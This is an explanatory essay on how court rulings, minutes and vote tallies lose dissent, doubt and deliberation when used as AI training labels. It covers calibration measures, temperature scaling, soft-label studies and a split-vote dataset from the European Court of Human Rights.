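# What Institutional Decision Records Leave Out When Used to Train AI Judgment

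## How a decision record becomes training data

A decision record is the document an institution keeps of a decision. A court issues a ruling, which states who won and usually why. A committee keeps minutes, a summary of the meeting that a secretary drafts and the members later approve. Some bodies also publish a vote tally, which counts the members for and against and sometimes names them. Judges, clerks and secretaries write these documents for the parties, the public and their own successors. Some AI developers now use them to train models to predict how a court or panel will decide. Others include millions of them in a language model's broader training data so that it learns legal and official writing.

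Four things can go missing between the meeting room and the page: dissent, doubt, deliberation and whole cases.

Recorded dissent is disagreement that appears in the official record, as a vote against or a dissenting opinion. A split vote is a decision on which the members did not all vote the same way. Hidden dissent is disagreement that members voice in discussion before voting with the majority, so a 7–0 tally doesn't show it. The tally also omits doubt, because a judge who went back and forth for a month and a judge who decided quickly each add one vote. Deliberation is the argument among members, meaning who raised which objection and what the others answered. Minutes compress it, and rulings mostly replace it with the reasons that prevailed. Archival selection is the process by which some decisions enter the available record and others do not. It leaves out whole cases, for instance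 when parties settle or a court leaves a judgment unpublished.

Institutions leave things out of their decision records for reasons unrelated to AI. Secrecy lets members speak frankly and change their minds without the parties, the press or a government learning who said what. A united front gives the decision more authority and gives the losing side less to use against it. A ruling also has to end the dispute, so it must state an outcome that a bailiff can carry out, such as eviction, even if the court was only 60% in favour of it.

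Sometimes the institution keeps the information and researchers drop it. The European Court of Human Rights includes the judges' votes in its judgments, but work on predicting those judgments has mostly scored models against the majority's decision alone, according to *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2024).

### Two routes into a model

Developers can use decision records to train a model to predict outcomes. They pair a description of each case with its outcome, give the model the description, and adjust the model when its prediction is wrong. This method reduces a fifty-page ruling to a one-word label, such as "violation".

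A decision record can also reach a model as text to imitate. In pretraining, the stage in which a language model acquires most of its general knowledge, the model processes a very large body of text and learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). It learns to predict the outcome of a case the same way it learns to predict the recitals and citations, with nothing marking the outcome as special.

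Recent open collections of pretraining data contain a large amount of official text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes eight terabytes of openly licensed text. It includes 6.7 million US court cases and more than 2.7 million US government documents, among them transcripts of congressional hearings. It also includes Hansard, the official report of UK parliamentary debates, with House of Commons debates from 1918 onwards. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of about two trillion tokens, of which over 407 billion, or roughly a fifth, come from financial, legal and administrative documents.

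*The KL3M Data Project* (Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz, 2025) supplies data for both routes. It gathered 132 million documents, most of them governmental or legal, and releases them as text for pretraining and as ready-made exercises. The exercises include classifying documents, for example by the official code for the type of lawsuit, and making predictions from court dockets and legislative histories.

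Text is much easier to get than labels. The Cambridge Law Corpus contains 258,146 UK court cases, but experts have annotated the outcomes of only 638, about one in 400. These figures come from the survey of earlier work in *SinhaLegal* (2026), a paper on a corpus of Sri Lankan legislation.

The text route loses less, at least in principle. A published dissent can enter the collection with the rest of the case, and Hansard has the speeches on both sides. But these are public arguments. They leave out what the judges told one another in conference, and a ruling that passed by one vote may read as firmly as a unanimous one. Archival selection also affects text. *HUKUKBERT* (2026) describes a language model for Turkish law whose developers first gathered about 11 million documents, or 27 gigabytes. Almost 21 of those gigabytes come from the Supreme Court of Appeals, the Council of State and the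 regional appeal courts. Local courts, the Constitutional Court, legislation and scholarship together make up less than a quarter of the text, so disputes that ended in a local court without an appeal contribute little to what such a model learns.

### Hard labels, soft labels and the loss

A hard label is a training target that gives one answer per case without showing how many people agreed. A soft label gives the share of people who chose each answer. If a court finds a violation by four votes to three, the hard label is 1 for "violation" and 0 for "no violation", while the soft label is 0.57 and 0.43.

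During training, a formula called the loss measures how far the model's prediction lies from the target, and the training procedure changes the model so as to lower it. The usual choice for this kind of task is cross-entropy:

loss = −Σ p(c) × log q(c)

Here p(c) is the target's share for answer c, q(c) is the model's probability for it, and the sum runs over all the answers. With a hard label, every term is zero except the one for the recorded answer, so the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that answer. The loss is 0.11 if that probability was 0.9 and 2.30 if it was 0.1, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. With a soft label of 0.57 and 0.43, the loss is lowest when the model outputs exactly those probabilities.

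Pretraining uses the same formula, with the next token of the document as the hard label.

### Two kinds of calibration

A model's probabilities can be good or bad in two separate senses, and the word "calibration" covers both.

Confidence calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often its answer equals the recorded one. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. The common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, say 0.7 to 0.8 and 0.8 to 0.9, and compares accuracy with average confidence inside each bin:

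ECE = Σ (share of all predictions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

A model can achieve a perfect expected calibration error (ECE) of zero without distinguishing between cases. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the example of a model that labels each of ten pictures "cat" with a confidence of 0.7. Seven of the pictures show cats, so the model's ECE is zero. A model that ignored the facts of every case and always gave a court's overall rate of violations as its prediction would also have an ECE of zero.

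Human calibration is the match between a model's probabilities and the spread of human votes on the same case. Where confidence calibration averages over many cases, this is a property of each single one. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, proposed several measures of it, of which the strictest is the human distribution calibration error, DistCE:

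DistCE = ½ × Σ |q(c) − v(c)|

Here v(c) is the share of people who chose answer c. If the judges split four to three in favor of a violation and the model gives a violation a probability of 0.90, the model's probability for each answer differs from the judges' share by 0.33, so DistCE is 0.33. The factor of one half keeps the measure between 0 and 1.

The two standards can conflict. Baan and colleagues point out that a model that reproduced the human votes perfectly would always pick the majority's answer, so its accuracy would be 100%, but its confidence would be lower wherever people disagreed. ECE counts this difference as an error, and their test on text labels with a hundred votes each confirmed this.

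Temperature scaling is a correction after training that divides a model's raw scores by one number, the temperature T, to make its probabilities more or less extreme. If z(c) is the raw score for answer c, the corrected probability is

q(c) = exp(z(c)/T) / Σ exp(z(k)/T)

where the sum in the denominator covers every possible answer k. A T above 1 pulls the probabilities together, a T below 1 pushes them apart, and the order of the answers stays the same. Guo and colleagues recommended the method after finding that the confidence of large modern networks ran well above their accuracy. The developer picks the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on a set of cases kept out of training. The labels on those cases thus decide which kind of calibration the correction serves, and in practice they are nearly always hard.

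### Seven judges and three questions

If each of a court's seven judges independently has a 60% chance of voting "violation" in a case, on average 4.2 of them will do so. The vote share is the fraction of the panel that votes for an outcome, so the expected vote share for "violation" is 0.60.

The court finds a violation if at least four of its seven judges vote for one. The probability of exactly k such votes is the number of ways to choose k judges out of seven, times 0.6^k, times 0.4^(7 − k).

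| Votes for a violation | Ways to pick the judges | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35 | 0.290 |
| 5 | 21 | 0.261 |
| 6 | 7 | 0.131 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.028 |
| Four or more | | 0.710 |

The outcome probability, meaning the chance that the institution as a whole reaches this decision, is therefore 0.71. It differs from the vote share because majority rule magnifies a lean among the judges. When the court finds a violation, the hard label is 1.

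The 0.60 is the probability that a judge picked at random would vote for this outcome, and the 0.71 is the probability that the court would reach it. The 1 records what happened in this case and is not a probability.

Readers of a confidence figure may also want to know what the law requires, but they can't tell from either 0.60 or 0.71. With the same votes and the same records, the court is right in 71% of such cases if the law, correctly read, makes this a violation, and wrong in 71% of them if it does not. Inferring the law from the votes requires some further reason to think that judges lean towards the right answer, and a table of outcomes cannot provide that reason.

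Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, observe that researchers sometimes read a model's predicted probabilities as the chance that the model is right and sometimes as the spread of human opinion. An even split between the answers might mean that people disagree, or that the model hasn't learned enough to favor any answer. They propose using the probabilities to represent only the spread of opinion and estimating the risk of error separately.

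The example is also simpler than a real court, where judges read the same file and talk to each other, so their votes are not independent. If all seven always voted the same way, the outcome probability would fall back to 0.60. If they voted independently, at least one judge would be on the losing side in about 97 cases in 100. The gap between vote share and outcome probability therefore depends on how the judges influence one another, which is part of the deliberation that the record tends to omit.

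### What a model learns from hard labels

In the case of the seven judges, a model trained only on ones and zeros need not end up with predictions near one or zero. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) comes close to saying the opposite when it states that collapsing votes into one label "forces models to express uniform confidence" where people systematically disagree.

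The table uses a large hypothetical set of cases like the one above, similar enough that the model cannot tell them apart. The hard label is "violation" in 71 of every 100 cases and "no violation" in the other 29. The table compares four probabilities the model might give to "violation" in every case. The last column applies the DistCE formula to the judges' underlying 60–40 lean.

| Model's probability | Average loss on hard labels | ECE | Distance from the judges' 60–40 lean |
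|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 0.71 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 1.34 | 0.28 | 0.39 |

The loss is lowest at 0.71. A higher prediction reduces the loss slightly on the 71 cases but increases it far more on the other 29. This illustrates a general result that Guo and colleagues cite, that on average only the true probabilities of the labels minimise cross-entropy. The figure 0.71 comes from the collection of records, not from any single one. Training on soft labels would instead lead to 0.60, the average vote share.

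The number of voters partly explains why researchers who study majority labels so often report overconfidence. If each judge still has a 60% chance of voting for an outcome, the probability that the majority votes for it is 0.65 with three judges, 0.71 with seven, 0.80 with seventeen and 0.98 with a hundred and one. With a very large panel, the majority almost never goes the other way, so the hard labels are nearly all 1 and the model rightly learns something close to 1. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) analyse the limiting case, a group of ambiguous examples in which the majority label is the same every time. They prove that temperature scaling on those labels pulls the model's confidence up towards 1, past the share of people who agree. The proof is sound for that case, but it does not cover a small court, whose close cases come out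 sometimes one way and sometimes the other.

Overconfidence about outcomes usually comes from overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training cases instead of what they have in common. The argument for 0.71 assumed that the model could not tell the similar cases apart, but a large network often can, by a name, a date or a turn of phrase. It can then memorise which applicants won, and its loss on each memorised case keeps falling as its confidence in the recorded outcome approaches 1. Guo and colleagues saw this happen in an image classifier. Late in training, its loss on unseen pictures got worse while its error rate improved from 29% to 27%. The network chose the right answer more often, but its confidence became less reliable, which a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed.

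Temperature scaling can repair some of this, depending on the target. Suppose an overfitted model outputs 0.95 for "violation" on new cases of the seven-judge kind. A developer who fits the temperature to recorded outcomes will choose about 3.3, which lowers the output to 0.71. Lowering it to the judges' 0.60 takes a temperature of about 7.3, and the developer needs the votes to find that number. Dogah (2026) argues in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* that the theoretical case for the method assumes each input has one certain label. This criticism is right when the method is used to estimate agreement, but it seems too strong for court outcomes, because the method works well on labels that vary from case to case if the outcome is what one wants to predict.

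Even with the votes available, a panel of seven is a small sample. Baan and colleagues (2022) say their measures require a reliable estimate of human opinion, and the text labels they used had a hundred votes each. If seven independent judges each had a 0.60 chance of voting one way, a model that output exactly 0.60 would still have an average DistCE of 0.15 against their actual tallies, because individual panels split three to four or six to one by chance. A model that output 0.71 would average 0.17, so it would take many cases to tell the two models apart.

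The remaining danger is that readers will mistake the probability of an outcome for the share of votes behind it. A lawyer who sees "violation, 71%" may think that about five of the seven judges would agree, when the expected number is 4.2. The misreading gets worse with larger bodies. If each of an assembly's 101 members leans 60–40, a perfectly calibrated model would give the outcome a 98% probability, even though about forty members would be expected to vote against it.

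## Image and text labels with every vote kept

In a real court, nobody can observe the judges' underlying lean. Some datasets come much closer to showing how their labellers lean, because dozens of people label each picture or sentence separately and every answer is kept. Researchers can train or correct a model on the majority label alone, then measure how far its probabilities are from the vote shares.

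Much of this work uses two datasets. CIFAR-10H, from 2019, covers 10,000 small, low-resolution photographs in ten categories, such as cat and dog, with about 51 human labels for each. ChaosNLI, from 2020, contains pairs of English texts. In its main part, annotators decide whether the first text implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. ChaosNLI selected pairs on which at most three of five earlier annotators had agreed, and collected 100 new answers for each. People disagree about the photographs mainly because the pictures are hard to see, and about the texts because they interpret the wording differently.

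### Why majority labels pull the temperature down

Tao and colleagues start with an artificial case in which they know the true split of votes. Points on a plane form three clusters. All annotators agree about the two outer clusters. In the middle one, 70% of annotators would give answer 1 and 30% answer 2, so the majority label there is always 1. They train a small network and then apply temperature scaling, using majority labels for both steps.

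They computed the expected calibration error (ECE) in two ways. Majority ECE, the usual version, compares the model's confidence with the majority label. Annotator ECE compares it with the answer of one annotator drawn at random, averaged over 100 draws. Temperature scaling cut majority ECE from 3.25% to 1.11% but raised annotator ECE from 6.26% to 9.64%. Two other standard corrections gave annotator ECEs of 9.70% and 9.65%. We would expect roughly this result if a third of the points lie in the middle cluster and the model's confidence is near 100% everywhere, because its confidence would then exceed annotator agreement by 30 points on a third of the data, or 10 points overall.

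To see the cause, suppose that for a single data point the network's raw score for answer 1 is 3 units above its score for answer 2, and the remaining answer is negligible.

| Temperature | Probability of answer 1 | Loss on the majority label | Loss on the 70–30 vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.992 | 0.01 | 1.46 |
| 1 | 0.953 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 3.54 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.61 |

When the loss is measured against the majority label, it keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, but when it is measured against the full vote, it is lowest at a temperature of 3.54, where the model's probability equals the 70% share. With majority labels, only the items that the model gets wrong keep the fitted temperature from falling toward zero, because greater confidence raises the loss on those items. The artificial data contain few such items, and the fitted temperature was 0.62, which made the model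 more confident than before.

The proof behind this makes three assumptions about a group of disputed items: the majority label is the same every time, the share of people behind that label is below 100%, and the model already gives the label a higher probability than that share on every item. Under these assumptions, the temperature fitted to majority labels is lower than the one fitted to votes. The first assumption fails for a small court like that of the seven judges.

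Outside the artificial example, temperature scaling on majority labels reduced annotator ECE in all eight combinations of dataset and model that Tao and colleagues tested, in one case from 27.8% to 10.6%. This is consistent with the proof, which does not imply that scaling makes calibration worse. On CIFAR-10H, with the image network ResNet-50, the fitted temperature was 2.03 with majority labels and 3.18 with votes. Both soften the model's confidence, but 2.03 doesn't soften it enough. So the artificial case, where scaling does harm, looks like a worst case, and the usual problem is that the correction is too small.

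Another proposition is that after such a correction, the error on an item grows with the disagreement about it. This assumes that the model is about equally confident on disputed and undisputed items. The paper argues that the result holds without this assumption, but that is true only if the model is more confident on disputed items. If the model were already less confident on those items, the effect would be smaller. In the three combinations that the researchers plotted, the error rose steadily with disagreement, and on ChaosNLI the error was between 19 and 25 points.

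### How much of the vote a correction needs

The obvious remedy is to keep the method but fit the temperature to the full vote. Tao and colleagues tried this, along with a more flexible correction that replaces the single temperature with a matrix of weights. The table gives the annotator ECE, in percent, for the two datasets with real votes. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are medium-sized language models, and ViT is another image network.

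| Dataset and model | Temperature, majority labels | Temperature, majority labels softened by the model's own doubt | Temperature, one random answer per item | Temperature, all votes | Matrix, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | 4.29 | 1.57 | 1.45 | 1.51 | 1.25 |
| CIFAR-10H, ViT | 4.48 | 2.37 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| ChaosNLI, RoBERTa | 10.55 | 4.16 | 2.82 | 3.22 | 2.57 |
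| ChaosNLI, DeBERTa | 11.63 | 2.65 | 3.20 | 3.45 | 3.19 |

With all the votes, the matrix correction removed 71–84% of the error left by ordinary temperature scaling. The paper's headline range is wider, 55–87%, because it includes two sets of skin-lesion images. No individual readings exist for those images, so the researchers simulated the dermatologists' readings, with disagreement that depends only on the diagnosis, not the image. The 71–84% range deserves more weight because it comes from real votes.

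The matrix's flexibility did not help on its own. When fitted to majority labels, the same matrix did slightly worse than a plain temperature on all four rows of the table, for example 11.55% against 10.55% on ChaosNLI with RoBERTa. A developer who has only majority labels can't make up for the missing votes with a more elaborate correction of the same kind.

Yet the column for softened majority labels shows error reductions of 9–77% across all eight combinations, without using individual votes. The method takes the model's average doubt about the majority answer and spreads that share of every label equally over all the answers. If the model gives the majority answer 80% on average, 20% of each label is divided equally among all the answers, including the majority one. This works when the model happens to be about as unsure as people are divided. On one of the skin-lesion sets the two didn't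 match. The method produced a temperature of 3.98, compared with 2.68 from the simulated votes, and the error fell by only 9%.

In the last row of the table, this method beats both corrections that use every vote, even though it has no information about who disagreed. This is possible only because annotator ECE is an average. It measures whether the model's general level of confidence is right, and a model can get that level right without identifying the disputed items.

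The most surprising column shows what happened when the researchers drew one person's answer at random for each item, ignored the rest and fitted the temperature to that. In all eight combinations the result was within 0.6 percentage points of the result from the full vote. The results are close because the average loss over many random draws is the same as the loss on the full vote. If 70% of people gave answer 1, for example, a random draw produces answer 1 seven times in ten. A temperature is one number, and the noise in individual draws cancels out over a large set. On CIFAR-10H about 250 pictures were enough to bring the error below 2%.

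One answer per item is enough to correct a trained model, but probably not to train one. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, trained networks on CIFAR-10H with one vote per picture, redrawn on each of 200 passes through the data. The loss against the full vote was 0.505, practically the same as with soft labels (0.510) and far lower than with majority labels (0.728). But when they kept each vote for 50 passes before replacing it, the loss rose from 0.503 to 0.669. A network can memorise a vote that stays fixed, whereas the temperature used to correct a trained model can't.

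A court or committee that keeps its votes secret could therefore release, for each of a few hundred past cases, the vote of one unnamed member chosen at random. A developer could use those votes to correct a model's general level of confidence. The choice must be random because the chair's votes, or the votes that members are content to publish, would probably lean towards the outcome and leave the model too confident. The releases would weaken secrecy somewhat, since a vote against the outcome reveals that the panel was divided. They would also do little to help a developer identify which other cases were close; for that, the developer needs the tally of each case.

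### Does calibration error mean anything when people disagree?

Baan and colleagues argued in 2022 that researchers should not use expected calibration error (ECE) on data where human votes are split, because a classifier that reproduces the votes exactly gets a poor score. On the ChaosNLI pairs they used, this perfect classifier had an ECE of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary RoBERTa model. Temperature scaling lowered RoBERTa's ECE to a nearly perfect 0.03, but its average distance from the votes (DistCE) only fell from 0.26 to 0.22. Fewer predictions were badly off after scaling, but fewer were also almost exactly right.

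Tao and colleagues reply by keeping the formula but replacing the majority label with a random annotator's answer, which removes the paradox. When the perfect classifier gives an answer 60% probability, a random annotator agrees 60% of the time, so the classifier's error is zero. They add that this matches the experience of a user who compares the model with one person's judgment.

The reply is sound but incomplete, because annotator ECE is still an average and a model that treats every item alike can score zero on it. DistCE would detect such a model. Tao and colleagues also suggest that developers who also need good majority ECE could first fit the model to the votes and then apply ordinary temperature scaling. If temperature is the only correction, the second step cancels the first, because dividing the scores by 3.18 and then by 0.64 is the same as dividing them by 2.03. Developers therefore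 have to choose between good annotator ECE and good majority ECE, or report two numbers.

The objection to measuring ECE against a majority label is weaker for courts than for annotators, because a court's majority decides the case. In ChaosNLI, the majority label is a convenience for researchers, and nothing is decided when 55 of 100 annotators choose it. A court's ruling is a definite event to predict, so ECE against it is meaningful.

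### Training on votes: large gains and almost none

Corrections after training change the model's ranking of answers little or not at all. Singh and colleagues report that training on the votes changes more. They trained small classifiers with soft labels and with hard labels on ChaosNLI, the harder pictures of CIFAR-10H, and a politeness dataset with about seven ratings per text. Soft labels improved accuracy only on ChaosNLI, from 51.8% to 55.3%, but they reduced the distance from the votes on all three datasets, measured as KL divergence (the part of the cross-entropy loss that a better prediction could remove). The paper gives the average reduction as 32%, but its table yields 32% for the pictures, 13% for ChaosNLI and 16% for politeness, an average of 20%.

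They also checked whether the models were less sure where people were more divided. On ChaosNLI, the correlation between the models' uncertainty and human disagreement rose from 0.13 to 0.28, which is still weak.

Other studies from 2026 found much less. HateXplain contains 20,148 social media posts, each labelled by three crowdworkers as hate speech, offensive or normal. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) trained one model on majority labels, one on soft labels and one with a separate output for each of 106 annotators. On 405 test posts where annotators were split between "hate speech" and "offensive", accuracy was 0.595 with majority labels and 0.605 with soft labels. That is a difference of about four posts, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.284). The per-annotator model did worse, at 0.553.

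Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no change in training can repair the damage and that the remedy has to come earlier, in how people label the data, but their accuracy figures can't establish that. Accuracy here means agreement with the majority of three people who split two to one. Suppose that 60% of the wider population would call a post hateful and 40% would call it offensive. Among panels of three that split over the post, the majority would choose "hateful" 60% of the time. Even a model that predicted these percentages exactly could score no better than 0.60 on such posts, so there may have been very little accuracy left to gain.

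The results for confidence were different. On the split posts that the models got wrong, average confidence was 0.710 with hard labels, 0.648 with soft labels and 0.495 with per-annotator outputs. These results are more relevant to overconfidence, but they are incomplete, because a model that is less confident about everything will also be less confident when it is wrong. A full test would compare the probabilities with the votes on every post.

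In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) ran that comparison on 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether each comment was sexist, and all three agreed on about two thirds of the comments. The researchers trained two Arabic language models with hard labels, soft labels and one output per annotator. None of the 16 comparisons with hard labels showed a difference distinguishable from zero in Macro-F1, a form of accuracy that gives both answers equal weight.

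On average, the models trained with hard labels missed the annotators' vote share by 25 points, those trained with soft labels by 24, and those with per-annotator outputs by 23 or 24. Soft labels brought the predictions closer to the annotators' vote share on disputed comments in seven of eight combinations of model and test set, but moved them further from it on unanimous comments in six. The predictions had moved towards the middle on both kinds of comment. Bazaid and Zubiaga then tested whether the models' uncertainty could pick out the disputed comments. They measured the chance that a disputed comment ranks above a unanimous one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best model scored 0.67, while a simple method that only counts words scored up to 0.60.

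Part of the apparent harm on unanimous comments may come from having only three annotators. If 80% of Saudi speakers would call a comment sexist, three of them will still all agree 52% of the time. The dataset then records the comment as unanimous, and a model that correctly predicts 0.80 is marked 20 points off. With 51 or 100 votes, such a comment would hardly ever get a unanimous vote.

Per-annotator models did better on the Arabic comments than on HateXplain, perhaps because of how the labelling was divided among annotators. The same three people labelled every comment in a given dialect, so each annotator's output had well over a thousand training examples. In HateXplain, some of the 106 annotators labelled as few as 50 posts. The researchers also averaged all 106 outputs, which blends the individual views into something like a majority vote. A court with a stable bench is more like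 the Arabic case.

### When annotators can say "unsure"

A vote leaves out how sure the voter was, so Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) also collected this in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*. They showed images of digits to 480 people, who answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten possible digits. Each image received about six sets of answers. Some images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the rest came from a set computer-generated to be ambiguous.

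Asking more people also corrects labeling mistakes, and earlier comparisons had included that benefit in the gains attributed to soft labels. The new answers changed the majority label on about 3% of the handwritten digits and 33% of the generated ones. Pavlovic and colleagues therefore compared soft labels with the new majority labels. Soft labels added 4 to 6 points of accuracy on generated images that divided people, and had a larger effect on probabilities. With LeNet, a small image network, they reduced the KL divergence from the human answers on disputed handwritten digits from 1.66 to 0.67. The divergence barely changed on digits that everyone agreed about (0.175 against 0.181), so these soft labels did not have the drawback seen in the Arabic data.

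Counting an "unsure" as half a "yes" instead of a full one changed the KL divergence by only about 0.01. This doesn't mean that doubt is uninformative, because both versions used it. A participant who said "yes" to 1 and "unsure" to 7 gave some weight to the 7 either way. The experiment tested how much weight to give an "unsure", but not the effect of ignoring those answers, which would be like a court counting only votes.

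Another result is somewhat encouraging for such a court. On the handwritten digits, the share of people who had expressed doubt about an image correlated with LeNet's confidence at −0.70 after training on soft labels, and at −0.47 after training on majority labels. Even with majority labels, the network learned from the images themselves to be somewhat less confident about those that more people tended to doubt.

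That may be the main reason the results differ so much between tasks. A smudge is visible in the image, so a network can learn that people disagree about smudged digits. Whether three Egyptians disagree about a comment on women's dress depends on where each of them sets the threshold for the label, and the comment gives few clues to that. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested whether six features of a text, including hedged language, predicted disagreement among human coders. Only length had a statistically significant effect.

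Legal disputes probably include both kinds of disagreement. A model might detect thin evidence from the case file, but a split over how much to defer to a government may depend on which judges hear the case.

### Asking language models to predict the spread

Large language models are trained on text containing many human opinions, so they might be able to estimate human disagreement without training on votes. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that findings so far show their estimates partly match human disagreement, and that results differ between models.

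*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest of these tests. It covers 60 set-ups, which combined models of five sizes with several ways of prompting them, on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. In 95% of comparisons, asking the model what share of annotators would say yes tracked human disagreement more closely than asking for the likely label ten times and counting the replies. However, repeated asking was usually better for predicting the majority label.

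Ni and colleagues also compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models, which developers train on problems with one checkable answer, such as mathematics. On items that strongly divided people, the reasoning models did better in only 18% of comparisons. In a small sample that the researchers read by hand, the reasoning models mostly assumed that all annotators would apply the guidelines the same way, while the chat models considered people's different backgrounds. Asking the chat models to think step by step helped, so reasoning at length does not in itself seem to be the problem. The models date from early 2025, so the exact figures are surely out of date.

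The language models did worse on the strongly divided items than a fixed answer would have. The minority on each of these items was between a third and a half of the annotators, so always answering "half the annotators" would miss by at most 17 points. The language models missed by 19 to 29 points, averaged over model sizes. Small models that the researchers trained on thousands of human votes usually did better, but this measure can easily mislead. On chatbot preferences, one of these small models missed by only 9 points on the divided items, yet its uncertainty on a random sample had a correlation of 0.003 with human disagreement, most likely because it was giving a middling answer to everything.

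Newer models have not clearly solved this. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to name the emotion in 2,000 Reddit comments, 40 times per comment. The spread of a model's replies correlated with human disagreement at 0.20 to 0.24, compared with 0.47 for a much smaller model trained on labels from the same dataset. Later corrections narrowed the gap by at most 14%. Repeated asking had done badly in the earlier tests, so the models might do better if asked directly.

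Bazaid and Zubiaga told GPT-5.6 Terra that three Arabic speakers had judged each comment and asked it how many had called the comment sexist. Given a few examples, it missed the true share by 20 points on average, slightly better than the 22 points of the best model they had trained. It also predicted the majority label more accurately this way than when they asked for a plain yes or no. But it scored between 0.54 and 0.62 at picking out disputed comments, about the same as the word-counting method. It was also stricter than the annotators. When asked for a plain yes or no, it often flagged religious advice about modest dress that all three had labeled not sexist.

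Prompts that ask for several viewpoints have a similar limit. In *Bridging the Gap*, Muscato, Li and colleagues (2025) used such prompts to have four small open models label hate speech and abusive language. The models improved at predicting the majority label but often failed to reproduce the full range of human answers, even with sample answers in the prompt. A developer who lacks a court's votes therefore can't rely on a language model to reconstruct them case by case.

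### Annotators who never meet

All these experiments assume, as Baan and colleagues state explicitly, that each annotator's answer is an independent draw from the same distribution. Fifty-one people who label a photograph separately supply 51 independent pieces of evidence about how people see it, but seven judges who have spent a morning in the same room supply fewer than seven, because they can influence one another.

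Suppose four of seven judges favour finding a violation before the discussion, and they then persuade two of the other three. The soft label rises from 0.57 to 0.86. If the last judge gives way for the sake of unity, the soft label becomes 1, the same as the hard label. Neither training on the votes, correcting with them, nor drawing one judge's vote at random can then recover the disagreement. These methods could recover hidden dissent only if the institution recorded what each member thought before the others spoke.

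Annotators also have no reason to vote against their own view, since nobody sees their answer and nothing depends on it. A judge may join a majority to strengthen a ruling or to keep a colleague's goodwill for the next case. Annotators are also easier to interchange than judges. Another fifty people would probably give much the same answers about a blurred photo of a cat, whereas one new appointment to a court of seven can reverse a four-to-three majority.

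The vote before discussion is not necessarily the better target. Some of the judges who changed their minds may have learned of a precedent they had missed, in which case their later votes reflect more knowledge. Others may only have been tired. Tallies from before and after the discussion would show how many judges changed their votes, but a record of the argument would be needed to show why.

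## The European Court of Human Rights and its split votes

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. Its judges deliberate in secret, but the court publishes their vote counts. Most datasets for predicting the court's decisions leave these counts out. Xu and colleagues recovered them, so they could repeat tests first run on annotators, this time on judges who had met and argued before voting.

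### Three kinds of bench

Under the European Court of Human Rights' *Rules of Court* (2025), benches of three sizes deliver judgments. A committee of three judges handles cases covered by settled case law. Its judgments must be unanimous, and if it cannot agree on one, the case goes to a chamber of seven. Chambers and the 17-judge Grand Chamber decide by majority. The Grand Chamber takes cases that raise a serious question about the Convention, sometimes after a chamber has ruled. Judges cannot abstain from a final vote on the merits.

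Any judge in a chamber or the Grand Chamber may attach to the judgment either a dissenting opinion or a statement of dissent without reasons. The president may ask the judges for their opinions before a vote. Those opinions could reveal dissent that the judgment doesn't record, but they stay secret, like the rest of the deliberations.

Committee judgments complicate any count of disagreement because they cannot contain a dissent. The European Court of Human Rights' *Analysis of statistics 2025* (2026) lists 914 judgments for the year, of which committees issued 622, or about two thirds. Chambers issued 286, which leaves six for the Grand Chamber. If a committee judge disagrees, the case goes to a chamber, and the record shows only how the seven judges there voted.

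Most applications never get a judgment. In 2025 single judges disposed of 27,488 applications, while 7,011 ended in a judgment, and the court does not publish the single-judge decisions individually. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), which describes a newer dataset of the court's cases, puts inadmissible applications at around 90% of the total. The dataset leaves them out because the court never decided whether a violation had occurred. That is reasonable, but a model's "70% chance of a violation" holds only for cases that reach a judgment, so someone deciding whether to apply would need a much lower figure.

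### How the researchers recovered the votes

Xu and colleagues' SV-ECHR dataset covers about 11,000 cases from 2001 to 2019. An applicant often alleges breaches of several articles of the Convention, and the judges vote on each, so each of the dataset's 17,604 entries pairs a case with one article allegedly breached.

The votes appear near the end of a judgment in standard sentences such as "Holds, by nine votes to eight, that there has been no violation". Xu and colleagues wrote text-matching rules to extract them and checked the results against 20 cases they had read by hand. The rules scored 0.81 on F1, a measure that falls both when they miss a vote and when they report a wrong one. The revised rules scored 0.98 on another 20 cases. The sample is small, but the wording is so regular that large errors seem unlikely.

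The court's public database, HUDOC, was less reliable than the judgments themselves. It had the wrong list of alleged articles for about 18% of the pairs and the wrong outcome for 292 pairs in the training set. Legal experts who worked on an earlier study, *From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2023), thought that HUDOC mostly registers the main allegation and omits the subsidiary ones.

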